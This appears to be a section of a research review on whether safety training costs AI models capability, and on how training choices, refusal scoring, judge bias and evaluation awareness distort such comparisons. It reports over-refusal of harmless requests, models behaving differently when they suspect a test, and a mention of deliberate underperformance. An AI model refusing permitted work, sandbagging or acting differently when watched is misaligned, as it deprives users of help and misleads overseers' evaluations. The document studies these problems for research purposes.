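where the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if training changed nothing. Suppose a model at first complies with a certain request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time. If training makes the two equally likely, the divergence is 0.37. If training reverses the proportions, it is 1.76.

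Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using a range of learning rates. Among models that fitted the training data equally well, those trained at higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the starting model. Rofin and colleagues explain that doubling the length of a step roughly doubles this rotation but less than doubles the improvement on the training data, so larger steps change the model more than is needed to reach the same fit.

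A model's KL divergence from its original version seems to predict lost ability better than the size of the weight change does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a small Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, then tested their older abilities. The divergence on the new task's prompts explained 71% of the variation in how much the models forgot. In a toy network that classified images, it explained 96%, while measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. When they trained the toy network on whichever correct labels required the least divergence, it kept more of its old ability than with any other method they tried.

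Other experiments found a weaker relationship between divergence and forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation was 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, but each correlation was calculated from only six models.

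KL divergence also limits how much a score can change. *TMS* (2026) proves that if answers are marked between 0 and 1, the average mark can change by at most the average of √(2·KL), with the divergence measured on the test's own prompts. A divergence of 0.005 therefore allows a change of at most ten points out of 100. But an answer's divergence is the sum of its tokens' divergences. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most fine-tuning runs had a divergence of up to 0.3 per token. At 0.3, the limit exceeds 100 points after two tokens, so it doesn't restrict the score on a long mathematical solution.

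Researchers could use KL matching, which means saving each variant at regular intervals and comparing copies whose outputs have diverged equally from those of a common starting model. They would need to measure the divergence on ordinary requests, since safety training is supposed to change the answers to harmful ones. If the gap between the variants disappeared after matching, the likely cause would be the amount of divergence. The values being taught could still contribute to the gap, because if teaching caution takes more divergence than teaching compliance, the extra divergence is an effect of those values, and matching would hide it. It would help to also compare the variants after equal numbers of training steps, which would leave that effect in.

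### Training only a small part of the weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts the ways in which training can change a model. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + s·BA.

B has r columns, A has r rows, and s is a fixed scale. The rank, r, is the number of independent directions in which the update can act. If W is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 1, A and B together contain 8,192 numbers, and the update can shift the layer's output along only one direction.

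In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three R1-distilled models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal, the set of refusals with one fixed trace. Training all the weights made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. Training with LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning performance close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model became slightly worse at programming and the 8-billion-parameter model became slightly worse at competition mathematics, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved.

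Both methods used the same refusals, so they taught the same values in the same wording. A model can evidently learn to refuse from DirectRefusal without losing much of its reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully trained models often refused to answer ordinary programming problems, so some of the apparent loss of reasoning under full training may have been refusals instead.

A rank of 1 was enough, and in the largest model it gave the best balance of safety and accuracy on AIME and close to the best on GPQA. Full training had changed most of that model's layers along the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, so most of what it changed was apparently unnecessary for refusing. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses, which may explain why such a small update is enough.

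LoRA trained for ten passes over the data, compared with five for full training. The reported batch sizes imply that LoRA took twice as many steps in the largest model and four times as many in the other two. To deal with this, the researchers tested every model after each pass and plotted its safety against its reasoning. The comparison then depends on each method's Pareto frontier, the set of saved copies that no other copy beats on both measures. If full training had offered a good balance after one or two passes, the plot would have shown it. The longer run gives LoRA ten chances to produce a good copy instead of five, but that advantage is small compared with the differences full training causes.

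#### Was full training too aggressive?

The learning rate is a more serious problem. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, for LoRA and full training, but LoRA usually needs a higher one. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compared the two methods for training a classifier of unsafe prompts, found that LoRA did best at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and full training at a tenth of that. The best rates for a reasoning model may be different, but 5 × 10⁻⁵ probably didn't suit both methods equally well.

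In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained Llama-2-7B and the much smaller GPT-2 with both LoRA and full training, trying many learning rates for each method, and plotted what each version learned against what it forgot. For every copy trained with LoRA, they found a fully trained copy that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. Earlier work had concluded that LoRA forgets less. Liu and colleagues could reproduce that result by keeping only the learning rate at which each method learned best, but full training also forgets less when its learning rate is lowered.

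Image models, however, provide some evidence that LoRA causes less forgetting than full training. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA reached 95.2% accuracy on a new task and kept 86.4% of the model's accuracy on an unrelated one, while full training reached 97.2% and kept 41.2%. Even at the lowest of four learning rates, full training kept only 55%. But *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports severe forgetting with standard LoRA. Mixing in text similar to the original training data and penalising KL divergence reduced this forgetting more than sevenfold, with no loss of learning on the new task.

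Xue and Mirzasoleiman show that the safety tax from DirectRefusal is largely avoidable, but they don't show that confining the update to one direction is the reason. Training all the weights on the same refusals at a tenth of the learning rate might have worked as well. To find out, they would have to try several learning rates for each method and compare the resulting models' reasoning at equal levels of safety.

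#### Why LoRA didn't help an instruction-tuned model

The benefit disappeared when Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried LoRA on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and tested it on following instructions instead of reasoning. They had a theoretical reason to expect this. In a simplified linear model, they prove that the loss on the old task is at most proportional to

(r − r_f) / D,

where r_f is the rank the new task needs and D is roughly the number of dimensions the old ability occupies. If refusing needs one direction and the update has five, the surplus is four. An old ability spread over 100 dimensions then loses at most 4% on the theory's scale, while one spread over five could lose 80%. They suggest that reasoning is the first kind of ability and following instructions the second.

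The chat model was also much smaller than the reasoning models and took different tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the kind of ability is the cause, though that is plausible. The chat-model result matters here because most helpful-only comparisons involve general assistants, and LoRA's success with reasoning models may not apply to them.

### A geometric theory of the tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical account of when safety training should reduce ability. It assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in a model's internal representations. Training shifts the representations by some distance, up to a limit B that depends on how much KL divergence the developer allows. If φ is the angle between the safety direction and a capability direction, the greatest possible safety gain S for a given change in capability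 C is

S = C cos φ + sin φ √(B² − C²).

When the safety and capability directions are at right angles, the developer can move the model the full distance toward safety without changing the capability. When they are 60 degrees apart, keeping the capability fixed still allows 87% of that safety gain. Young calls cos²φ the tax rate, where φ is the angle between the directions, so the tax rate at 60 degrees is 0.25.

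Part of the overlap between safety and other capabilities should shrink as models grow. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features have to share space. If m capabilities overlap with safety only because of this crowding, they add about m/d to the total tax rate in a model with d dimensions. For 200 such capabilities, that is 0.05 with 4,000 dimensions and 0.0125 with 16,000. The part that doesn't shrink comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation, whereas arithmetic should overlap with safety only by accident.

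Young proposes experiments but reports none. Before safety training, researchers would locate the safety direction and the direction of each capability, and compute each capability's tax rate. They would then safety-train the model and check whether the capabilities with the highest rates suffered most. Repeating this with larger and larger models would show which rates fall towards zero and which level off. The results would mean little if the larger models were also trained with different data or learning rates.

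However, the proposed tax rate squares the cosine, which removes its sign. Angles of 60 and 120 degrees therefore have the same rate, even though a shift straight towards safety improves the capability at 60 degrees and harms it at 120. A test would need to keep the sign to distinguish a tax from an improvement.

The theory is untested, but it usefully separates the direction of a change from its distance. Two variants could learn the same values, and so move in the same direction, but lose different amounts of ability because one moved further.

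### Which stage comes last

Developers often put safety training last, so some of the performance loss that seems to come from training in values may come from the order of the stages. This is hard to check with existing models. For example, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares OLMo 3 models from several training stages, but notes that the branches also differed in their data and objectives.

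Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, varied the order of safety and helpfulness training. The study used four open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters as agents that carry out tasks with simulated tools. Most requests were legitimate but risky, such as one to increase a patient's medication that didn't state the new dose. Other language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. Plaut then trained the agents on preferences for safer attempts and on preferences for more helpful ones, in one order or the other. Both orders used the same data and amount of training.

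To measure how much safety survives, Plaut uses the formula

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only).

For instance, if a model scores 2.6 after safety training alone, 1.2 after helpfulness training alone, and 2.38 after safety training followed by helpfulness training, then (2.38 − 1.2)/(2.6 − 1.2), or 84%, of the safety gain survives. The actual average was also 84%, both at the default setting and at one that let the models change more. (An earlier version of the paper, with three models, reported 94% at the default setting.) In the opposite order, only 11% or 4% of the helpfulness gain survived, depending on the setting, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

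In this experiment, agents trained on safety last were about as unhelpful as those trained on safety alone. Someone who compared only these agents with a helpful-only version would blame the whole loss of helpfulness on safety training, though a different order would have avoided some of it. Agents trained on safety first kept most of their safety, even though many studies of chat models have found that later training erodes it, which is the usual argument for training safety last.

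The order didn't eliminate the trade-off. Across all the training runs, helpfulness fell as safety rose, roughly along a straight line, and training on both at once gave a result near the same line. Yet some of the models that supplied the training examples, such as GPT-5.1, scored well on both, so the tasks don't require a trade-off. Plaut had far fewer examples for the combined training, which may be why it didn't find behaviour that was both safe and helpful.

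Weak helpfulness training could also explain the lopsided results. If it had little effect, safety would remain almost intact afterward, and helpfulness would seem to vanish after safety training. Plaut doubts this explanation but hasn't ruled it out. Helpfulness on this test also isn't the same as ability, because an agent that refuses a task outright typically gets 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, however capable it is.

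### How many settings did each variant get?

Training involves many choices, including the learning rate, the batch size and when to stop. Even with identical settings, runs with different seeds give different scores. Developers usually try several runs and report the best, so the variant with more runs has an advantage.

Suppose values have no effect on ability, and runs of either variant average 75 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the scores follow a bell curve and the runs are independent, the best of n runs should exceed the average by the following amounts.

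| Runs tried | Standard deviations above average | Points above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

If the developer reports the best of 20 helpful-only runs and the best of two safety-tuned runs, the expected scores are 77.8 and 75.8. The helpful-only variant appears two points more capable, even though the values had no effect on capability. A company may instead put much more effort into tuning the safety-tuned model it sells than into tuning a helpful-only variant it needs only for internal tests, and the comparison would then understate how much the values reduce capability.

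Testing the chosen models again on new questions removes only part of this gap. If half of the variance comes from luck with the questions and half from real differences between runs, the expected gap falls from two points to one. The remaining point is a real difference in ability, but it comes from searching through more runs.

Machine-learning researchers have known for years that unequal tuning can distort comparisons. In 2017, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom found that an older language model design beat several newer ones after careful tuning, which suggested that earlier comparisons had used badly tuned baselines. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues proposed that researchers report the expected best score for each number of settings tried, instead of a single best score. The winner can depend on how many settings are tried. If one method's scores average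 70 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 69 with a standard deviation of 2, the first method's expected best score is one point higher after one setting, but the second's is about 0.9 higher after 20.

The same number of attempts can also help one method more than another. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, full training beat LoRA by 2.1 points when both used learning rates chosen in advance. LoRA's preset rate scored 3.4 points below the best rate tried, while full training's scored only 0.2 points below. That 3.2-point difference is larger than full training's lead. Training each method with 15 seeds made the averages more precise but didn't correct for LoRA's poorly chosen rate.

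The measure developers use to choose the best run also matters. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools and tested it on a range of older abilities. The settings that produced the highest tool-use score caused severe forgetting. Lowering the learning rate and batch size reduced that score by only 1.03 points and raised the score on older abilities by 9.27 points. With Llama-3.1-8B and a different task, gentler settings beat the original ones on the new task and caused almost no forgetting.

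Safety training presents the same choice. A developer who picks the run with the fewest harmful answers may lose nine points of general ability to gain the last point of safety, and then report the loss as an effect of training in values. Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing settings by the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in old abilities, or by the largest gain that keeps forgetting below a fixed limit. The gentler settings for Qwen score 8.24 points higher under the first rule. If the developer picks the helpful-only variant for its ability and the safety-tuned one for its refusals, part of the gap between them comes from that difference in aims, even if both had the same number of runs.

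## Can the test itself create the gap?

A test can create a gap of several points between two equally able variants, most easily by marking refusals as wrong answers. The answer format, the sampling settings, the choice of questions and the instructions to judges can also favour one variant. And if one variant identifies prompts as likely tests more often than the other, that alone may make the two behave differently.

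### Refusals marked as wrong answers

Suppose both variants take a test of 100 biology questions. The helpful-only model answers all of them and gets 70 right. The safety-tuned model refuses 12 and gets 63 of the other 88 right. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 63% and trails by seven points. If the examiner leaves the refused questions out of its score, it gets 63/88, or 71.6%, and leads by 1.6 points.

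Studies handle refusals differently. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, counts refused attempts on one benchmark as failures and reports the refusal rate separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity test, excludes refused runs from the pass rate. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of breaking into computer systems, reran any task that a model refused. Only 6 of the 648 runs that involved writing exploits ended in refusal, so rerunning had little effect there.

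How refusals were scored mattered a lot for Claude Fable 5 on a chemistry test. *onepot-Bench 0* (Wang, Tyrin and Boiko, 2026) tested 13 models on 800 questions about the properties of molecules, such as their weight or number of rings. Fable 5 refused more questions as its reasoning effort increased. The researchers scored it once with refusals marked wrong and once with Claude Opus 5 answering the questions it refused.

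| Reasoning effort | Questions refused | Score, refusals wrong | Score, Opus 5 filling in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 85.8% | 90.1% |
| Medium | 60 | 86.5% | 93.0% |
| High | 75 | 87.5% | 96.4% |

When refusals are marked wrong, extra reasoning appears to add only 1.7 points, because refusals also increased and hid most of the improvement. The last column overstates Fable 5's performance, since Opus 5 supplied about 71 of the correct answers at high effort. Opus 5 scored 95.9% by itself, so Fable 5 trails it by 8.4 points when refusals are marked wrong and leads it by half a point when Opus 5's answers are counted.

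### What the answered questions can show

If a model answers a of n questions and gets c right, its accuracy if it had answered every question would be between c/n and (c + n − a)/n. For the safety-tuned biology model, that range is 63% to 75%. The helpful-only model scored 70%, so the safety-tuned model could be from seven points less able to five points more able. The scores would show that the safety-tuned model had lost ability on this test only if the helpful-only model had scored above 75%, and that it had gained ability only if the helpful-only model had scored below 63%. These bounds do not account for chance error, which adds further uncertainty.

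The 71.6% is a good estimate of the safety-tuned model's overall accuracy only if the 12 refused questions are about as hard as the other 88. Comparing it with the helpful-only model's 70% is misleading because the 70% covers all 100 questions. If the refused questions were harder and the helpful-only model got 3 of them right, it got 67 of the other 88 right, or 76.1%, which puts the safety-tuned model 4.5 points behind on the same questions. If they were easier and the helpful-only model got 11 right, it got 59 of the other 88 right, or 67.0%, which puts the safety-tuned model 4.5 points ahead.

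Refusals usually cluster by subject. In the chemistry test, most of Fable 5's refusals were on questions about biologics, which are large molecules such as proteins. With refusals marked wrong, its score on biologics fell from 66% at low effort to 60% at high effort. The score rose from 86% to 95% when Opus 5 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Someone who saw only the first pair of scores would think that more reasoning made the model worse at biologics.

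A fair comparison therefore scores both variants on the questions both answered, and also gives the bounds for the full test. Scores on those shared questions still can't show whether safety training damaged the model's knowledge of the subjects it refuses to discuss. At a minimum, researchers should publish separate counts of correct answers, errors and refusals so that readers can calculate the bounds themselves. *SafeMol* (2026) reports the usefulness of its safety-tuned chemistry model both on all harmless requests and on those the model did not refuse.

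### Unable or unwilling?

Asking the same question in another form can show whether a model lacks an ability or declines to use it. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a question about whether a precursor of chemical weapons has a smell. Claude Opus 4.6 refused when the question named the compound but answered correctly when it gave the compound's structure in chemical notation, so the model evidently had the knowledge. Refusals of this kind lowered its score by two correct answers.

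The same study also found refusals that suggest missing ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 28 questions about smell receptors because it could not determine the answer. If a researcher groups these with safety refusals and drops them all, the score will not reflect the model's lack of knowledge.

Some refusals come from the provider's filters rather than the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* counts these separately from the model's own refusals. *Dual Standards* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini moderated sensitive statements more through their websites than through their developer APIs. Researchers should therefore test both versions through the same interface.

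A refusal is a problem for a user with a legitimate task, whatever caused it. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), models refused 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries. A court clerk who needs a translation isn't helped by a model that could produce it but refuses. For that clerk, a figure like the 63% in the biology example describes usefulness better than one like the 71.6%, although an unnoticed error could do more damage than a refusal.

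Refusing a dangerous request is what the developer intended, so a total refusal rate doesn't measure this loss either. *RefusalBench* (2026) ranks models on biology prompts by Youden's J, roughly the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of legitimate ones refused. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and had a higher J. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but its J was close to zero, meaning it refused both kinds of request at nearly the same rate.

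Refusals also matter to the commercial argument for helpful-only models because they affect customers' experience of the product. *User preferences for large language model refusals*, an analysis of choices on the comparison site LMArena, found that proprietary models refuse more than open ones but still have larger market shares. Proprietary models also give better answers, which may outweigh the refusals.

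### Answer formats and sampling settings

Many tests use a program that looks for the answer in a fixed place or form. The program may miss a correct answer if a safety-tuned model puts a warning before or after it. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier research in which formatting choices alone moved accuracy by as much as 76 points on some benchmarks. Format probably also contributed to some of the odd starting scores in Xie and colleagues' rewriting study.

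The opposite mistake is to treat every unreadable answer as a refusal. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if no valid answer can be extracted from it, so a failure to follow the required format can be scored as a refusal. Unreadable answers should be counted separately, and a person should read a sample of them from each variant.

A token limit can cut off a correct line of reasoning and leave an unreadable answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave all the models in their study the same limit of 1,024 tokens, because a tighter limit for some would have mixed up the effect of the model with the effect of the limit. An equal limit can still be unfair. If the safety-tuned variant generates 300 tokens about whether a request is harmful, a limit just high enough for the helpful-only variant will cut off more of the safety-tuned variant's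 answers. The limit should be high enough that neither variant often reaches it.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, should instead be tuned separately for each variant. Suppose both variants score 74 at a low temperature, but at a high one the helpful-only variant scores 73 and the safety-tuned variant 70. A researcher who tests both only at the high temperature will report a three-point gap that would disappear at the low one. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2022 programming test by choosing the best sampling settings for each model.

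The fair procedure is to try the same number of settings for each variant on practice questions, then use the best for each on the real test. A bad setting can also hide a real difference. In a pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a misconfigured sampling parameter added enough noise to hide the entire effect they later reported.

System prompts can change how often a model refuses. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), researchers ran classic psychology experiments on language models, including one about favouritism between groups. Giving the model either of two personas sharply reduced its refusals. Favouritism was then measured on a different set of answers in each condition, so a difference could reflect which questions the model was willing to answer. A study of two variants should test both with the same several system prompts.

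### The choice of questions

A benchmark with more sensitive questions will show a larger gap if refusals count as wrong. Biologics made up a fifth of the chemistry test. Having Opus 5 fill in for Fable 5 at high effort raised the score on the full test by 8.9 points, but without the biologics questions the increase would have been only about two points. Changing the mix of subjects in a benchmark can therefore make the gap much larger or smaller.

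Tasks unrelated to harm, such as ordinary mathematics or programming, are the best test for a general loss of ability, because neither variant has much reason to refuse them. Sensitive tasks are still necessary because a loss might appear only on them. Researchers should report results for the two kinds of task separately.

Some benchmarks measure excessive caution by pairing harmless requests with harmful ones that look similar. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page describes one with 450 prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. The page reports results for 81 models, all run without a system prompt, and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a similar pairing in FORTRESS, a benchmark that covers weapons and political violence. *BioTIER* also cites a study of 32 models in which models that blocked more of the toxic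 prompts tended to refuse more of the harmless ones.

Saturation is common in ability tests too. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. If both variants score 98%, the test can't reveal much loss of ability, even if there is one. A comparison meant to show that safety tuning doesn't reduce ability needs questions that the helpful-only variant often gets wrong.

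### What judges have been told to reward

For open-ended tasks, people or other language models judge the answers, and their instructions can decide the result. Suppose judges compare the two variants on 100 prompts. The answers to 88 are equally good, so each variant wins 44. The safety-tuned variant refuses the other 12, which ask for something harmful. Judges who reward only helpfulness will favour the helpful-only variant by 56 to 44, and judges who penalise harm will favour the safety-tuned variant by the same margin. Neither result measures a difference in ability. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers had been told to reward only helpfulness when they preferred the helpful-only assistant.

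AI judges may favour refusals even without such instructions. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B compare about 50,000 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had already compared. The table shows how answers that refused on ethical grounds did against the other answer in the pair. The last column is calculated from the others and counts a tie as half a win.

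| Judge | Won | Lost | Tied | Wins plus half of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 34.5% |

Pasch emphasises that GPT-4o picked ethical refusals as the winner almost four times as often as users did. But GPT-4o also declared far fewer ties on ordinary answers, and it picked refusals as the loser about as often as users did. Counting ties as half a win shrinks the difference from 23 points to 12. The remaining bias seems specific to ethical refusals, because by this measure GPT-4o and users rated technical refusals, such as those for lack of current data, about equally. If a safety-tuned variant refuses 12% of prompts, a 12-point bias on those would raise its overall result by about 1.4 points.

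Both of Pasch's judges are old, but newer ones have biases too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias and found that even strong judges were highly susceptible to several. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 AI judges the same items with the instructions worded in two ways. After allowing for how often a judge disagrees with itself, they found that rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from one to five, and by 3.4 to 5.7 points on three tasks with two possible answers. Ratings on a scale therefore seem a poor way to detect a small loss of capability.

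Judges can also refuse. In the same study, Claude Sonnet declined about a quarter of the time when asked to compare passages of COVID-19 research. If researchers drop those comparisons, they again select the questions by subject.

What counts as a refusal depends on the judge. In *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests that would shift power, two AI judges disagreed on whether 151 of 2,880 responses were refusals. In 133 of these cases, only the judge the researchers adopted labeled the response a refusal, so choosing the other would have lowered the overall refusal rate by about four percentage points. The researchers checked their judge against five people who did not know which model had written each response. They told the judge to assess the content and ignore the tone, so a response that gave substantial help after some warnings did not count as a refusal.

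Hiding the variant's name from judges is sensible, but they can still recognise it from a refusal or a familiar warning. It helps to have judges mark correctness separately from whether the model should have answered, and to analyse the prompts that one variant refused separately from the rest.

### Awareness of being tested

Language models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and say so in their reasoning. If one variant does this more often than the other, the same test may affect the two differently. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes two opposite risks. A model that suspects it is being tested may try to pass, or it may comply more readily with harmful requests because it assumes that doing so will have no real consequences.

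Post-training changes how often models voice this suspicion. The blog post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares saved copies of an open model on 444 safety prompts. The model often mentioned being tested after supervised fine-tuning, much less often after preference training, and more often again after reinforcement learning. The training data explain part of this. On safety prompts that appeared in both datasets, 21% of the fine-tuning answers mentioned a possible test, compared with 8% of the preferred answers used in preference training. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, also found a large increase after reinforcement learning, but preference training made little difference on their two benchmarks. Two variants that branched off at different stages could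 therefore differ in how often they mention being tested.

Safety training may contribute to the gap by making a model more likely to suspect that it is being tested. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, many of the internal features that grew during Claude Sonnet 4.5's alignment training were related to fake or suspicious content. Suppressing some of them made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

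Feng and colleagues give a reason for caution about concluding that a model behaved well because it noticed the test. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, they found neurons whose activity changed when the model wrote about being tested, and held them at their normal level. Mentions of tests almost vanished and refusals fell, but refusals fell even in runs that had never mentioned a test, from 56.5% to 46.4%. About half of the overall fall came from the neurons' direct effect on refusal. The missing mentions explained only 4–10%, an estimate consistent with zero, and unexpressed awareness of the test explained at most 39–47%. Accuracy on tests of general ability did not change, so in this model the awareness-related neurons affected willingness to comply far more than ability.

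Raw comparisons can also exaggerate the effect because prompts that look like tests tend to invite refusals too. In one comparison in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused 75.1% of the time when they suspected a safety test and 44.9% when they suspected a capability test. In a more closely matched comparison, mentioning a safety test raised refusals by 3.9 points, and mentioning a capability test raised them by 0.8, which could be chance. The difference between the two kinds of test therefore fell from 30 points to about three, and even the matched groups were not selected in quite the same way.

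Reading the reasoning traces cannot rule the problem out. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a different style when they seemed to be under evaluation. After the researchers removed every detected mention of a test from the reasoning, a seven-point difference in style remained in one model and a 65-point difference in a smaller one. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that unspoken awareness of a test can affect results, but not how often it does.

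A more practical check is to give both variants the same questions in two forms, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like a real user's request. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that more realistic inputs reduced the detectable signs of unspoken test awareness inside a model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing system prompt instructions to reflect on the situation eliminated test awareness even in capable models. If the safety-tuned biology model rose from 63% to 66% with realistic wording while the helpful-only model stayed at 70%, three points of the original seven-point gap would come from how the test was presented. If both rose by three points, the new wording probably just made the questions easier. The check would not catch deliberate underperformance of the kind seen in helpful-only Opus 4.5 if it occurred with both wordings.

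## Which experiments have changed the values and little else?

A few experiments have changed a model's values while keeping most of its training the same, but they mainly tested the models' conduct. Experiments that tested general ability have usually varied the amount of safety data instead, and found small average differences. Nobody appears to have given otherwise identical models different values, or neutral training, and then tested their mathematics and programming.

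### Adding safety data

Researchers can isolate the effect of safety data by keeping the ordinary training data fixed and adding increasing numbers of safety examples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* with three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. They started with 20,000 general instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, and added up to 2,000 harmful instructions with safe answers from GPT-3.5, most of them refusals. LLaMA 7B trained without these additions was close to a helpful-only variant, since 44 of the first 50 answers it gave to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made the answers much less harmful.

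The table gives LLaMA 7B's scores, in per cent, on yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) and everyday physical reasoning (PIQA).

| Safety examples added | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.16 | 34.8 | 79.65 |
| 500 | 77.13 | 34.8 | 79.54 |
| 1,000 | 77.16 | 35.2 | 79.33 |
| 2,000 | 77.09 | 34.6 | 79.33 |

The average of the three scores fell by 0.2 points between the first row and the last. In Falcon 7B, another model in the study, it rose by 0.2 points. But the safety examples changed what the models were willing to answer. After training on 2,000 of them, LLaMA 7B responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

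Bianchi and colleagues added the safety examples without removing any other data, so the largest dataset was 10% bigger than the smallest. That difference is small, and extra training could hide a loss as easily as cause one. Their use of LoRA at a rank of 4 is a bigger limitation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman later found that LoRA largely avoids the safety tax in reasoning models, so training all the weights might have caused a larger loss. The three tests are also multiple-choice, so a model could get worse at writing long solutions without losing points.

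Bianchi and colleagues also varied the phrasing of the safety examples. They trained some models on the original red-teaming questions, such as how to break into a house, instead of the same requests rewritten as instructions. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often, while their ability scores again barely changed. How much a given number of examples improves safety therefore depends on their phrasing.

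Meta ran a larger experiment of this kind for *Llama 2* (2023). It trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share grew, the models handled risky prompts much better, and their average helpfulness score stayed the same. Meta's researchers suggest that they had enough helpfulness data to prevent a drop in helpfulness, so a developer with less data might see one.

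Meta measured helpfulness only with a preference model, so the experiment can't rule out a loss of mathematical or programming ability. The models refused more harmless requests as Meta added safety data. The model trained on all the safety data refused only about 0.05% of the ordinary helpfulness prompts, but it refused a far larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked harmful.

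### Removing safety data

For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without the safety data in its finished supervised fine-tuning mix. The full mix had 939,344 prompts, of which 110,983, or about 12%, concerned safety or other requests that a model should not simply carry out. The researchers apparently did not replace the removed prompts, so the model trained without them had about 12% less training.

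They also tried removing 100,000 everyday conversations between users and GPT-4, which came from a dataset called WildChat. They did not intend this as a control, but it shows roughly what happens when the mix loses a similar number of examples that aren't about safety. In the table, the first column of scores is the average of the 11 tests that don't measure safety.

| Training data | Average of 11 tests | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming | Safety |
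|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 57.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| Without safety data | 56.5 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 84.5 | 74.7 |
| Without WildChat | 55.6 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 95.2 |

The average score published in *Tulu 3* drops by 2.1 points when the safety data is removed, but that average includes the safety score. Without the safety score, the drop is 0.6 points. These results support the researchers' description of the safety data as "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it hardly affects other skills. Removing the safety data improved mathematics by about a point and worsened programming by nearly two.

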